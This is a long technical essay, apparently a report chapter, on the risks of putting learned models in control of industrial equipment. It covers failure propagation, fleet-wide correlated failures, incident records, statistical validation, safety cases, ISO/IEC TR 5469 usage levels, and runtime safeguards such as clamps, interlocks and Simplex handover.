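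The margin below the 95 °C trip has shrunk from 23 degrees to 7, so an ordinary disturbance of 8 degrees, harmless before, now sets off the safety function. If demands on the safety function rise tenfold, from one every two years to five a year, and it fails on 0.5% of them, dangerous overheating goes from about once in 400 years to once in 40. If, a tenth of the time, someone is close enough to be burned, injuries go from about once in 4,000 years to once in 400. These figures are rough because a per-demand failure probability applies only to low-demand mode.

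A series of small changes can use up the same margin. Koelemij describes how an attacker could manipulate an autonomous system into making changes that are each plausible but together bring the plant closer to danger. A model whose inputs have drifted could make similar changes without an attacker.

Koelemij also argues that risk comes from a model's authority to act, not its capability. That is a little too strong because, as he acknowledges, a persuasive wrong recommendation can lead an operator to make the same change. But a model with authority can make the change directly, while an advisory model gives the operator a chance to question a recommendation of 88 °C for the syrup.

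The robot arm leaves much less time. At two metres a second, it travels half a metre in a quarter of a second, before a person could react. A wrong movement drops a case of bottles if the arm is fenced in and its power is off whenever anyone is inside the fence, but the same movement could break someone's skull if people share the arm's space. The model's score on accuracy tests would be the same in both cases.

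### How a stop spreads, and what it costs

Two machines are tightly coupled when there is little stock or spare time between them, so trouble in one quickly reaches the other. At full speed the bottling line handles about 69 bottles a minute, so a table holding 350 bottles between the capping machine and the robot gives the robot about five minutes of work. A three-minute stop at the capping machine doesn't interrupt the robot's work, but a twenty-minute stop leaves it idle. The filling machine upstream also has to stop, and the syrup waiting in the hot tank may become unfit to use. If ten machines in a row have no buffers between them and each works 99% of the time, with unrelated stops, the line works only about 90% of the time.

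Equipment can also be coupled through a shared supply. If the tank's model suddenly calls for full steam, pressure may fall at a pasteuriser on the same boiler. The pasteuriser's controller then opens its own valve to compensate, which lowers the pressure further. Foster (2026), in *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, warns that a flawed model at one point in a power grid or large factory can spread instability in this way. The article gives no measured cases, but the mechanism is familiar from conventional control.

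There seems to be no well-sourced average for the cost of an hour's downtime, and one figure could hardly apply to both a bakery and a refinery, but a plant can estimate its own. If each bottle sells for €0.50 and its materials cost €0.30, an hour's stop loses about 4,170 bottles and €830, unless the plant can make up the production later. The 30-second stops for camera alarms would cost about €5,500 a day, while rejecting the 999 good bottles would cost about €500. A full estimate would add spoiled syrup, cleaning, restart time and penalties for late delivery. In tightly coupled plants, these extras may exceed the lost sales.

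Stops also have a safety cost, because someone may have to go into the machinery to find out what is wrong.

### One faulty model on many machines

Suppose the company runs 20 bottling lines, and each line's inspection model has a 1% chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that five or more lines fail on the same day is less than one in 700,000. If every line runs the same model and the cause is in the model itself, the chance that all 20 fail together is 1%.

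The average number of failed lines is the same in both cases, 0.2 a day. A company can usually cope with one stopped line by sending a technician and drawing on stock, but it may not have enough technicians or stock for 20. An average failure rate therefore understates the risk of putting one model everywhere.

An industrial model could fail across a whole fleet after an update, as ordinary software did in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, or after a change that reaches every site, such as a supplier's new cap colour. Differences between devices may limit the damage, since some faults appear only with a particular chip or software library, but they also make it harder to work out why some lines failed and others did not. There seems to be no well-documented public case of such a failure, so the size of the risk has to be estimated by reasoning.

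A shared model has advantages too. An error found on one line leads to a correction for all of them, and rare errors appear sooner across 20 lines than on one. The company gets that benefit only if the lines don't all receive the new version at once.

### What the incident record contains

None of ten industrial cases from 2018 to 2026, drawn from incident databases, an accident register and the press, involves a confirmed failure of a learned model in production. Ten cases are far from a full count, but their causes are still informative.

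The best known case is from November 2023, when a robot crushed a man to death at a plant that packs bell peppers in Goseong, South Korea. The Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently taken the man for a box. Police then contradicted this. In The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an investigator describes a simple machine without AI that picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Another officer said that the man had come close with a box in his hands, which probably set off the robot. Early evidence pointed to human error, although police were still checking the machine for defects. If the officer was right, even a perfect box detector would not have saved the man, because he was holding a box. Preventing the death would have required keeping the robot from moving while he was within reach.

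In September 2026 another palletising robot killed a man in the same county. According to the company filing quoted in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), two workers had gone in to check a fault. One came out, thought his colleague had left too, and pressed the reset button. *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026) reports the labour ministry's finding that nobody had applied lockout and tagout, the practice of locking a machine's power off and labelling the lock during repairs. With no lock on the power, the mistaken reset restarted the robot and killed the man still inside, whose normal job was driving a forklift.

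Two American cases are similar. In 2021, a robot at Tesla's Texas factory pinned an engineer whose team was updating software on three robots. All three should have been off, but one was still on, according to The Washington Times (2023). The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 case in which a worker adjusted a sensor, had the robots restarted, watched two cycles, and was struck and killed after stepping in during the third.

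Missing guards explain two more injuries. Police found no safety cover on a conveyor that fatally injured a food worker in June 2026, according to Seoul Shinmun's *아워홈 용인공장 끼임사고 하청 노동자, 37일 만에 숨져* (2026). The Machine Record's *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture* describes a 2021 accident at a station without a light curtain, a row of beams that stops a machine when a hand breaks one.

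The AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* describes a production shortfall at Tesla, which was making 500 fewer Model 3 cars a week than its target of 2,500 and borrowed Panasonic employees to help assemble batteries by hand. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, partly blamed excessive automation. An automatic classifier lists AI as the main cause, but a note in the same entry, under another classification scheme, attributes the shortfall to management's misallocation of resources and reports no link to the robots' performance. The note is more convincing because the entry doesn't identify any learned model that failed.

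Three cases remain unclear:

- AI Incident Database's *Incident 242* attributes a 2021 death at an Indian car-parts factory to a "sensor snag". It rests on one press report and lists the system's developer as unknown.
- OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) describes footage of a humanoid robot thrashing while attached to a crane. Software wrote the entry and inferred an AI malfunction from the robot's behaviour, but nobody has established the cause.
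- OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) is the likeliest to involve a learned model, because the robot was imitating human movements. It happened in a development test, though, and the robot may simply have copied a kick correctly.

Such databases can overcount as well as undercount. The OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023), another machine-written entry, includes the Texas accident on the grounds that the robot was "likely AI-enabled or automated", a test that almost any robot accident would meet.

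Under-reporting could easily hide model failures that caused minor injuries. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 injury claims, each described in one to three sentences. In 55% of the claims, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they couldn't tell whether it had power. They did not record whether a learned model was involved, and descriptions that leave out a cage would rarely mention a model. Tesla's injury report to the county, quoted by Fortune (2023), recorded a "laceration, cut or open wound" from a robot, a description that doesn't indicate what software was running.

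Lost production is even easier to miss, because a company has little reason to disclose that it scrapped a day's output because of its model. The lack of public cases is almost no evidence that such losses are rare.

Deaths are harder to hide because police or labour inspectors usually investigate a death at work. Suresh and colleagues cite a federal count of 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017. But an investigator who finds a missing lock may not go on to examine the model's inputs and version, so a death involving a model is more likely to be attributed to another cause than to go unreported. Under 3% of EU manufacturers used AI to optimise production in 2024, so exposure was also low. There would be few confirmed deaths even if the models were fairly dangerous, so the record can't show that they are safe.

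In four of the ten cases, the victim was inspecting, repairing or updating a robot, or had just done so. A model that raises frequent false alarms would send people to do this work more often, and an investigator might blame a resulting accident on human error.

### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In a February 2026 press release, *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*, the research and advisory company Gartner predicts that such a shutdown, much larger than any of these cases, will happen by 2028. In its main hypothetical example, a model that helps balance a power grid mistakes demand for instability, then disconnects parts of the grid or cuts off customers across whole regions.

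The forecast rests on such examples and on the judgement of Gartner analyst Wam Voster, who expects the cause to be something like a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal. The press release gives no data, method or probability, and it refers clients to a longer report. It also doesn't define how much infrastructure would have to shut down, or for how long, so it will be hard to tell whether the prediction came true. The scenario is plausible because grids are tightly coupled and the effects of a wrong command can spread quickly. But a misplaced decimal in conventional software could cause the same blackout, so investigators would have to show that the AI made a difference.

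## How much evidence validation needs

Because so few incidents are on public record, a plant has to gather its own evidence about whether a model is safe. How much it needs depends on what the engineers are claiming when they sign off a model as fit for the plant. According to the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state exactly what it covers.

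### Accuracy, operating range and dangerous failures

Suppose the syrup tank's model predicts the temperature to within one degree on 98% of 2,000 recorded readings. If the readings are independent, the sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points, but the 98% applies only to readings like the recorded ones. It can also hide poor accuracy under some conditions. If 4% of the readings come from cold deliveries, a model that is right on 62% of those and 99.5% of the rest still scores 98%.

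A stronger claim covers a stated range of operating conditions. The engineers might claim that the model meets the one-degree limit for sugar syrup delivered at 10 to 35 °C, at any normal flow, with a probe that reads at most half a degree too high or too low. They then have to test the whole range, including combinations of conditions that rarely occur in the records. Five conditions with three levels each give 243 combinations, and running 20 tests of each takes 4,860 tests.

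A bound on dangerous failures is harder to support, because it concerns events that may never occur in testing. At the tank, a dangerous failure might be an output that would heat the syrup past 95 °C if nothing intervened, and the claim might be that this happens less than once in a million hours. Average accuracy is weak evidence for such a claim, because a model can be accurate to a tenth of a degree for years and then set the steam to full when a sensor fails.

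### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same unknown probability p of a dangerous failure, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually ask when such a record would become a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 1%. The same rule works for hours of continuous operation. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

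| Claim: dangerous failures per hour below | Failure-free hours needed | On one device | On 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |

These four limits are the upper ends of the SIL bands for continuous operation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the same numbers of hours in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. Ladkin and Littlewood interpret it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, which the calculation doesn't show.

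The difference matters when most candidates are bad. Suppose a company tests 100 models, of which 10 never fail and 90 fail at just above the permitted rate. All 10 good models finish the test without a failure, but so do four or five of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the models that pass are bad.

Good models can also fail the test. A model that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows still fails the test about a quarter of the time. After a single failure, the engineers can continue the test if they leave the model unchanged, but the requirement rises from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. If they correct the model, the count starts again because it is a new model.

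In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) made the classic case against trying to prove very low failure rates by testing. They calculated that, for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, even 10,000 copies on test would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from a different calculation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Without earlier reason to trust the software, 1,000 hours without a failure justify only an even bet that it will survive another 1,000.

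Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't avoid the problem, because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, even though the standard acknowledges that such reliability is hard to demonstrate.

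Functions that act only on demand are easier to test. To show that the tank's 95 °C trip fails on fewer than 1% of demands, engineers need 300 successful trips, which take 150 hours if each staged overheating lasts half an hour. They can't shorten testing this way for a model that adjusts the setpoint all day, and counting its individual predictions doesn't help. On a 10-millisecond cycle, a day without failures gives 8.64 million correct predictions and an upper bound of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per prediction. But the model makes 360,000 predictions an hour, so the bound is still one failure every eight hours, the same as if engineers had counted 24 hours without failures.

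### A thousand devices for 125 days

Running 1,000 devices at once reduces 342 years to 125 days, but only if the devices are used in the same way, their failures are independent and the model doesn't change. If 990 of the tanks hold sugar syrup and 10 hold glucose syrup, the glucose tanks contribute only 30,000 hours. For a plant that uses glucose, the bound is one failure in 10,000 hours, a hundred times weaker than the bound for the whole fleet.

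Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have the same distribution as past ones. A similar distribution isn't enough, because software can behave completely differently after one unusual input. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No plant can literally meet this condition, since no two years of deliveries and weather are the same. A fleet's record is better treated as evidence about the conditions the fleet has operated in.

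A 125-day trial that starts on 1 January ends in early May, so a northern fleet would accumulate 342 device-years without a summer. Failures are also unlikely to be independent. If warm deliveries make the model fail, it will fail on many tanks at once. Suppose the 1,000 tanks stand at 20 sites, and the tanks at each site share the same syrup and weather. For failures caused by those conditions, the trial provides closer to 60,000 site-hours than 3 million device-hours of evidence, and the bound rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

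Failures also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) notes that the inputs that trigger a fault often arrive in runs, and that one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more. It reports that assuming test results are independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a reliability claim far too optimistic, depending on how reliable the software is and what the tests showed.

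Updates limit how much evidence each version of a model can collect. If the company retrains its model every month, 1,000 devices collect about 730,000 hours on each version, enough for a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁶ on a model that is about to be replaced. Discarding the evidence from earlier versions would be wasteful, but counting all of it would be rash. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much old evidence can count when a self-driving vehicle moves to a new environment. They assume 90% confidence that the new environment is no more dangerous than the old one. In their example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment replace about 120 in the new one, and further old evidence adds less and less. The vehicle's software stays the same, so the example doesn't justify even this much credit after retraining.

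The value of a clean record as evidence also depends on noticing every failure. If the logs record only half of the dangerous failures, 3 million apparently clean hours support a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour instead of 10⁻⁶. A log that records only "error" can also mislead, because it mixes false alarms with missed dangers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such logs can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

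Some errors are hard to classify. If the tank's model cuts the steam and the syrup stays safe, the log doesn't show whether the syrup would have overheated otherwise. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened, usually in a simulator, so even a record from the real plant may depend on simulation.

### What earlier evidence and proof can add

The rule of three does not use anything the engineers knew before the trial. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more than anyone can justify. Zhao and colleagues instead ask for a single statement, such as "we are 80% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour". Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least confidence after the trial.

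With no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. It puts the 80% at exactly 10⁻⁷ and the other 20% just above the limit the engineers want to prove. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to, b the limit and n the number of clean hours, then

confidence that the rate is below b ≈ θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)).

For a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the formula gives these requirements:

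| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | None |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. For a single device, that confidence has to be very high, since 90% confidence would still require about 95 years of operation. Most of the assurance therefore has to exist before the trial starts.

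That prior confidence also needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. They also point to simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Few learned controllers have a long record like this, so the approach suits the tank's separate trip much better than its model.

Formal proof can replace some testing. An engineer might prove that a small network's output stays between 70 and 74 °C for every possible input. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies to a mathematical description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. The engineer's proof wouldn't show that 74 °C is safe for a new syrup, or that the probe reads the temperature of the whole tank. In a later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011),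 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

Proof is more useful for a small, simple part of the system. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a complex channel that does the normal work and a simple one that can bring the equipment to a safe state. Testing supports a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the complex channel, while proof and review leave a 10⁻³ chance that the simple one contains any fault at all. With another 10⁻⁵ for causes that defeat both, the total is

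10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The example mixes probabilities per hour and per demand, so it only illustrates the method. In it, shared causes account for about ten elevenths of the remaining risk, so making the complex channel ten times better would barely change the total. At the tank, a shared cause might be two temperature probes in the same cool spot.

Two learned models checking each other would be much harder to justify, because neither is simple enough to prove correct. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true rate could be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

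### Simulators and test rigs

A process simulator calculates how the tank would respond to each command, so engineers can test the model without heating any syrup. If 1,000 computers each simulate 100 hours of operation per hour, they complete 3 million hours in 30 hours. Engineers can also simulate rare events more often than they really happen, as long as they correct for this when calculating the failure rate. If the real pump stops once in 10,000 hours, and the model fails dangerously in 2% of simulated pump stops, these failures would occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour in real operation.

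A purely simulated test may miss faults in the installed device, such as late outputs or a bad conversion to 8-bit numbers. Hardware-in-the-loop testing covers these by putting the real controller and edge device on a bench. A computer simulates the tank, sends the controller the electrical signals that a real probe would send, and reads back the valve command. Because the hardware runs in real time, 3 million hours of testing on one rig would take 342 years. It therefore makes sense to search for difficult cases in the fast simulator and replay them on the rig.

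Cheap computing has removed much of the limit on testing time that Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993. They accept this in their 2011 article, but argue that the main doubts are then about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result is correct. If that program accepts 90 °C for every syrup, a billion simulated hours won't reveal that 90 °C spoils one of them.

The simulator may also be wrong. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty within a known model from uncertainty about whether the model describes reality. Engineers can deal with the first by varying the syrup's thickness or the amount of limescale between runs. But if the simulator assumes that the syrup is always perfectly mixed, no number of runs will reproduce the overheating near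 the coil when the pump stops.

Comparing the simulator with plant recordings reveals some of these errors, but only for conditions that occurred during the recordings. Bloor and colleagues describe another approach for batch processes, which trains a controller on an approximate model and then continues training it on the true process. The further training can improve control, but it changes the controller that passed the simulated tests.

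### DEPLOY-RL

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal method for deciding from simulated tests whether to approve a controller. The method is for reinforcement learning, in which a controller, called a policy, learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

The plant starts by writing a stress contract, which defines how often the policy is expected to face conditions such as sensor noise, delay and drift. By default, 70% of scenarios are normal and 30% are stressful. The contract also sets the highest acceptable failure probability, here 5%, and names a conventional fallback controller. Each simulated run gets a score that combines how often the policy broke its limits, how bad the worst cases were and how long it took to recover. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure, and a policy that fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios counts as unsafe.

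The method then searches for the boundary between conditions the policy can handle and those it can't. A statistical model predicts the score for untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method runs the next simulation where the predicted score is close to 0.8, the uncertainty is large and the conditions are likely under the contract. This is more efficient than spreading tests evenly, because most evenly spread tests would cover conditions where the answer is already obvious. The search needed 152 runs on average, compared with 185 for the alternative that needed the fewest and 280 to 320 for two others.

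A neural network converts the search results into a risk score between 0 and 1. To find out how far to trust that score, the researchers scored 500 other policies that they had already tested separately and labelled 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. An unsafe policy with a risk score of 0.97 gives an error of 0.03, while a safe policy gives an error of zero, because overestimating risk is harmless. They sorted the 500 errors and took the 451st smallest as a safety margin. This technique, called conformal prediction, requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but the new policy has to be comparable to the 500.

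The decision follows from the risk score and the margin:

- If the score plus the margin is at most 0.05, the plant deploys the policy.
- If the score alone is above 0.05, the plant rejects it.
- In any other case the method abstains, and the fallback controller runs the process.

With a margin of 0.03, a policy that scores 0.01 is approved, one that scores 0.04 leads to abstention and one that scores 0.08 is rejected.

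Jang and colleagues tested the method on a company's papermaking simulator and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant. These are some of the averages across the two:

| Method | Approved policies that were unsafe | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Deep ensemble, the best baseline | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| Search for the most harmful scenarios (AST) | 9.2% | 81.4% |
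| Fixed grid of tests | 13.0% | 77.0% |

Coverage is the share of policies that receive a definite answer, whether approval or rejection, so the share approved may be well below 88.6%. When the researchers adjusted every method to 85% coverage, DEPLOY-RL had 4.8% false approvals and its closest rival had 7.2%, a smaller advantage than in the table. Without the option to abstain, false approvals rose to 16.4%.

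The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits to 10% the chance that a policy put through the process is both unsafe and approved. A plant manager is more likely to ask what share of the approved policies are unsafe, and that share can be higher. If the method approves 50 of 100 policies, up to 10 of those 50, or 20%, could be unsafe. If it approves only 20, up to half of them could be. The 4.4% was measured in these tests, and no theorem guarantees it elsewhere.

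The guarantee also fails if engineers train 20 policies and submit only the one that looks best, because that policy is no longer comparable to the calibration set. And it depends on the stress contract being accurate. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, false approvals rose to 7.2%. At 30%, they reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%.

All of these tests were simulated. Jang and colleagues say their guarantees are relative to the simulator, and they recommend checking its accuracy and running the policy in shadow mode before relying on an approval. The failure limit is also far looser than any in the rule-of-three table. A Tennessee Eastman run represents 48 hours, so a 5% limit allows about one failure in 960 hours. A failure here is a low score, which isn't necessarily dangerous. The method can screen out poor controllers, but it can't support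 a claim of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

### Safety cases

No single source of evidence is enough, so engineers can combine several in a safety case, a written argument that connects a specific claim to the evidence for it. At the tank, the claim might be that version 7 of the model, when choosing setpoints between 70 and 74 °C for sugar syrup, causes fewer than one demand on the 95 °C trip every two years. Separate parts of the argument would cover the range of syrups and temperatures tested, the timing of the installed device, the limits in the PLC and the independence of the trip.

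This claim is modest because the trip provides most of the risk reduction. Two years is 17,520 hours, so the rule of three requires 52,560 hours without a model-caused demand. That is six years on one tank or about 110 days on 20 similar ones, subject to the same conditions as any fleet record. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour for the model alone would take 57 times as long. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini recommended this approach of designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need extreme reliability.

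A safety case can also be just a collection of favourable documents. Assurance 2.0, an approach that Salako and Muhammad describe, tries to prevent this by requiring safety cases to address "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, explicitly. For the tank, these would include a probe in a cool spot, a supplier who changes the syrup and a log that misses failures. Each needs either an answer backed by evidence or a narrower claim. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that there was little hard evidence of how much good development practices improve reliability, so a record of such practices isn't a sufficient answer.

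The claim can also be limited in time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how regulators could approve a new aircraft type because they are confident in its first six months of operation with a small fleet, then use the failure-free record from that period to support approval for the next six months with a larger fleet. A plant could do the same with a model if it keeps the version fixed and is prepared to withdraw approval if a failure occurs.

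## Limits that hold when the model is wrong

The syrup tank's safety case relies on the PLC to keep the setpoint between 70 and 74 °C, and on a separate trip to shut off the steam at 95 °C. Both have to work when the model is wrong, and that depends on where they run, how fast they act and what they share with the model.

### Three uses of AI around a safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI. A model can carry out a safety function, such as stopping a robot when a camera shows someone too close. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as the tank's 95 °C trip does. Engineers can also use AI to help design a safety function, for example to draft the trip's logic.

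TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), also classifies AI by technology and by use. Existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I technology, such as a simple linear formula with parameters chosen by an engineer. They cover Class II only partly, but extra methods, such as additional testing, can fill the gap. For Class III, no known methods can fill the gap. A neural network is likely to be Class II or III, even if the software library that runs it is Class I.

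The usage level describes the AI's relation to the safety function.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions | Camera model that stops a robot |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but can't make its decisions | Model that checks the trip's probe for faults |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Model that drafts the trip's logic |
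| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automatic decisions | Model that suggests test cases |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Model that chooses the tank's setpoint |
| D | Stays outside, with enough separation to have no effect | Cap inspection on a separate network |

Existing standards are enough for Class I at every level. At levels A1 to C, Class II needs additional requirements and Class III has no accepted route. At level D, a plant can use any class and let the model keep learning while it runs.

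That makes level D attractive and easy to claim when it doesn't apply. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) assigns it to a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread inside a ship during refuelling. Operators can use the forecast to act before the gas reaches the concentration that triggers an emergency shutdown. The shutdown works without the forecast, but the forecast is meant to make shutdowns rarer. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, so the hydrogen system and the tank's setpoint model both seem to belong there. These levels are guidance rather than requirements, and a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in October 2026.

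### Clamps, rate limits, watchdogs and interlocks

A clamp replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted one. If the tank's model outputs 88 °C, the PLC uses the upper limit of 74 °C. A rate limit caps how fast a value can change. At half a degree a minute, a move from 70 to 74 °C takes eight minutes, which gives the operator time to notice. The tank's rate limit should apply only to increases, so that it never delays cooling.

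A watchdog timer detects a model that has stopped responding. The PLC restarts the timer whenever a new result arrives, and if the timer reaches, say, three seconds, the PLC returns to a fixed setpoint of 72 °C. If the model crashes, another program on the edge device may keep sending the model's last result, so the PLC should restart the timer only when the result comes from a fresh sensor reading.

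Foster recommends allowable ranges, rate limits and safe states that the model can't override. All three belong in the PLC, because a fault that crashes the edge device would also disable any limits running on it.

Choosing the range is harder than programming it. A clamp at 74 °C doesn't protect a syrup that spoils at 73 °C. But TR 5469 warns that if the range is too narrow, the output may follow the limiter, and the model adds nothing. Fixed limits also work poorly when a command's safety depends on the state of the process. A steam valve that is 60% open may be safe when the syrup is at 60 °C but dangerous at 94 °C. If the model controls the valve directly, the largest permitted opening has to shrink as the syrup gets hotter. Barrier functions, a method from control theory, can calculate such limits by finding the commands that keep the process inside a safe region.

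A hardwired interlock uses an electrical circuit instead of a program. For example, a temperature switch in a steam-heated tank cuts the current that holds the steam valve open when it reaches 95 °C, and a spring closes the valve. A software update can't change this circuit, and a power cut also closes the valve. But the switch responds only to the temperature at its own location, and the valve can still stick open.

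### Handing control to a simpler controller

An interlock usually stops the process, but the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001, can keep it running. A complex controller normally runs the process, and a monitor switches control to a simple, proven one when necessary.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list: a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output contains the original items in the right order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even when the fast program fails.

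A monitor often can't tell whether a control command is correct, but it may be able to predict whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's, can handle. For this to work, the simple part must run correctly and on time despite faults in the complex software, and those faults must not be able to corrupt it.

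According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a common mistake is to treat every safe state as recoverable. A car travelling at 50 km/h one metre from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but it can't brake in time. A monitor that waits until the process reaches its safety limit therefore acts too late.

Suppose the plant also makes caramel in a small electric cooker that must not exceed 180 °C. At full power, the caramel heats at 2 °C per second. The monitor needs up to 1 second to detect a problem and 0.5 seconds to switch controllers, and the caramel may keep heating for 4 seconds after that. In those 5.5 seconds it can gain 11 °C, so the model has to lose authority at 169 °C:

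handover temperature = limit − fastest heating rate × total delay = 180 − 2 × 5.5 = 169.

This calculation includes inference time only if the monitor uses a model to estimate the temperature, for example from a thermal camera, instead of reading an ordinary probe. The table assumes that the recipe needs at least 155 °C.

| Detection time, including inference | Total delay | Handover temperature | Usable range |
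|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5.5 s | 169 °C | 14 °C |
| 2 s | 6.5 s | 167 °C | 12 °C |
| 4 s | 8.5 s | 163 °C | 8 °C |
| 8 s | 12.5 s | 155 °C | None |

Engineers need to set the handover temperature using the detector's worst-case time. If a detector usually takes one second but occasionally takes four, the handover has to happen at 163 °C. If the reading can also be 2 °C too low, it has to happen at 161 °C.

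A slow control model reduces the usable temperature range even if the monitor is fast. If the model acts on readings that are three seconds old, the caramel can gain 6 °C before it reacts. The model would have to start reducing power by the time the caramel reaches 163 °C to avoid a handover at 169 °C.

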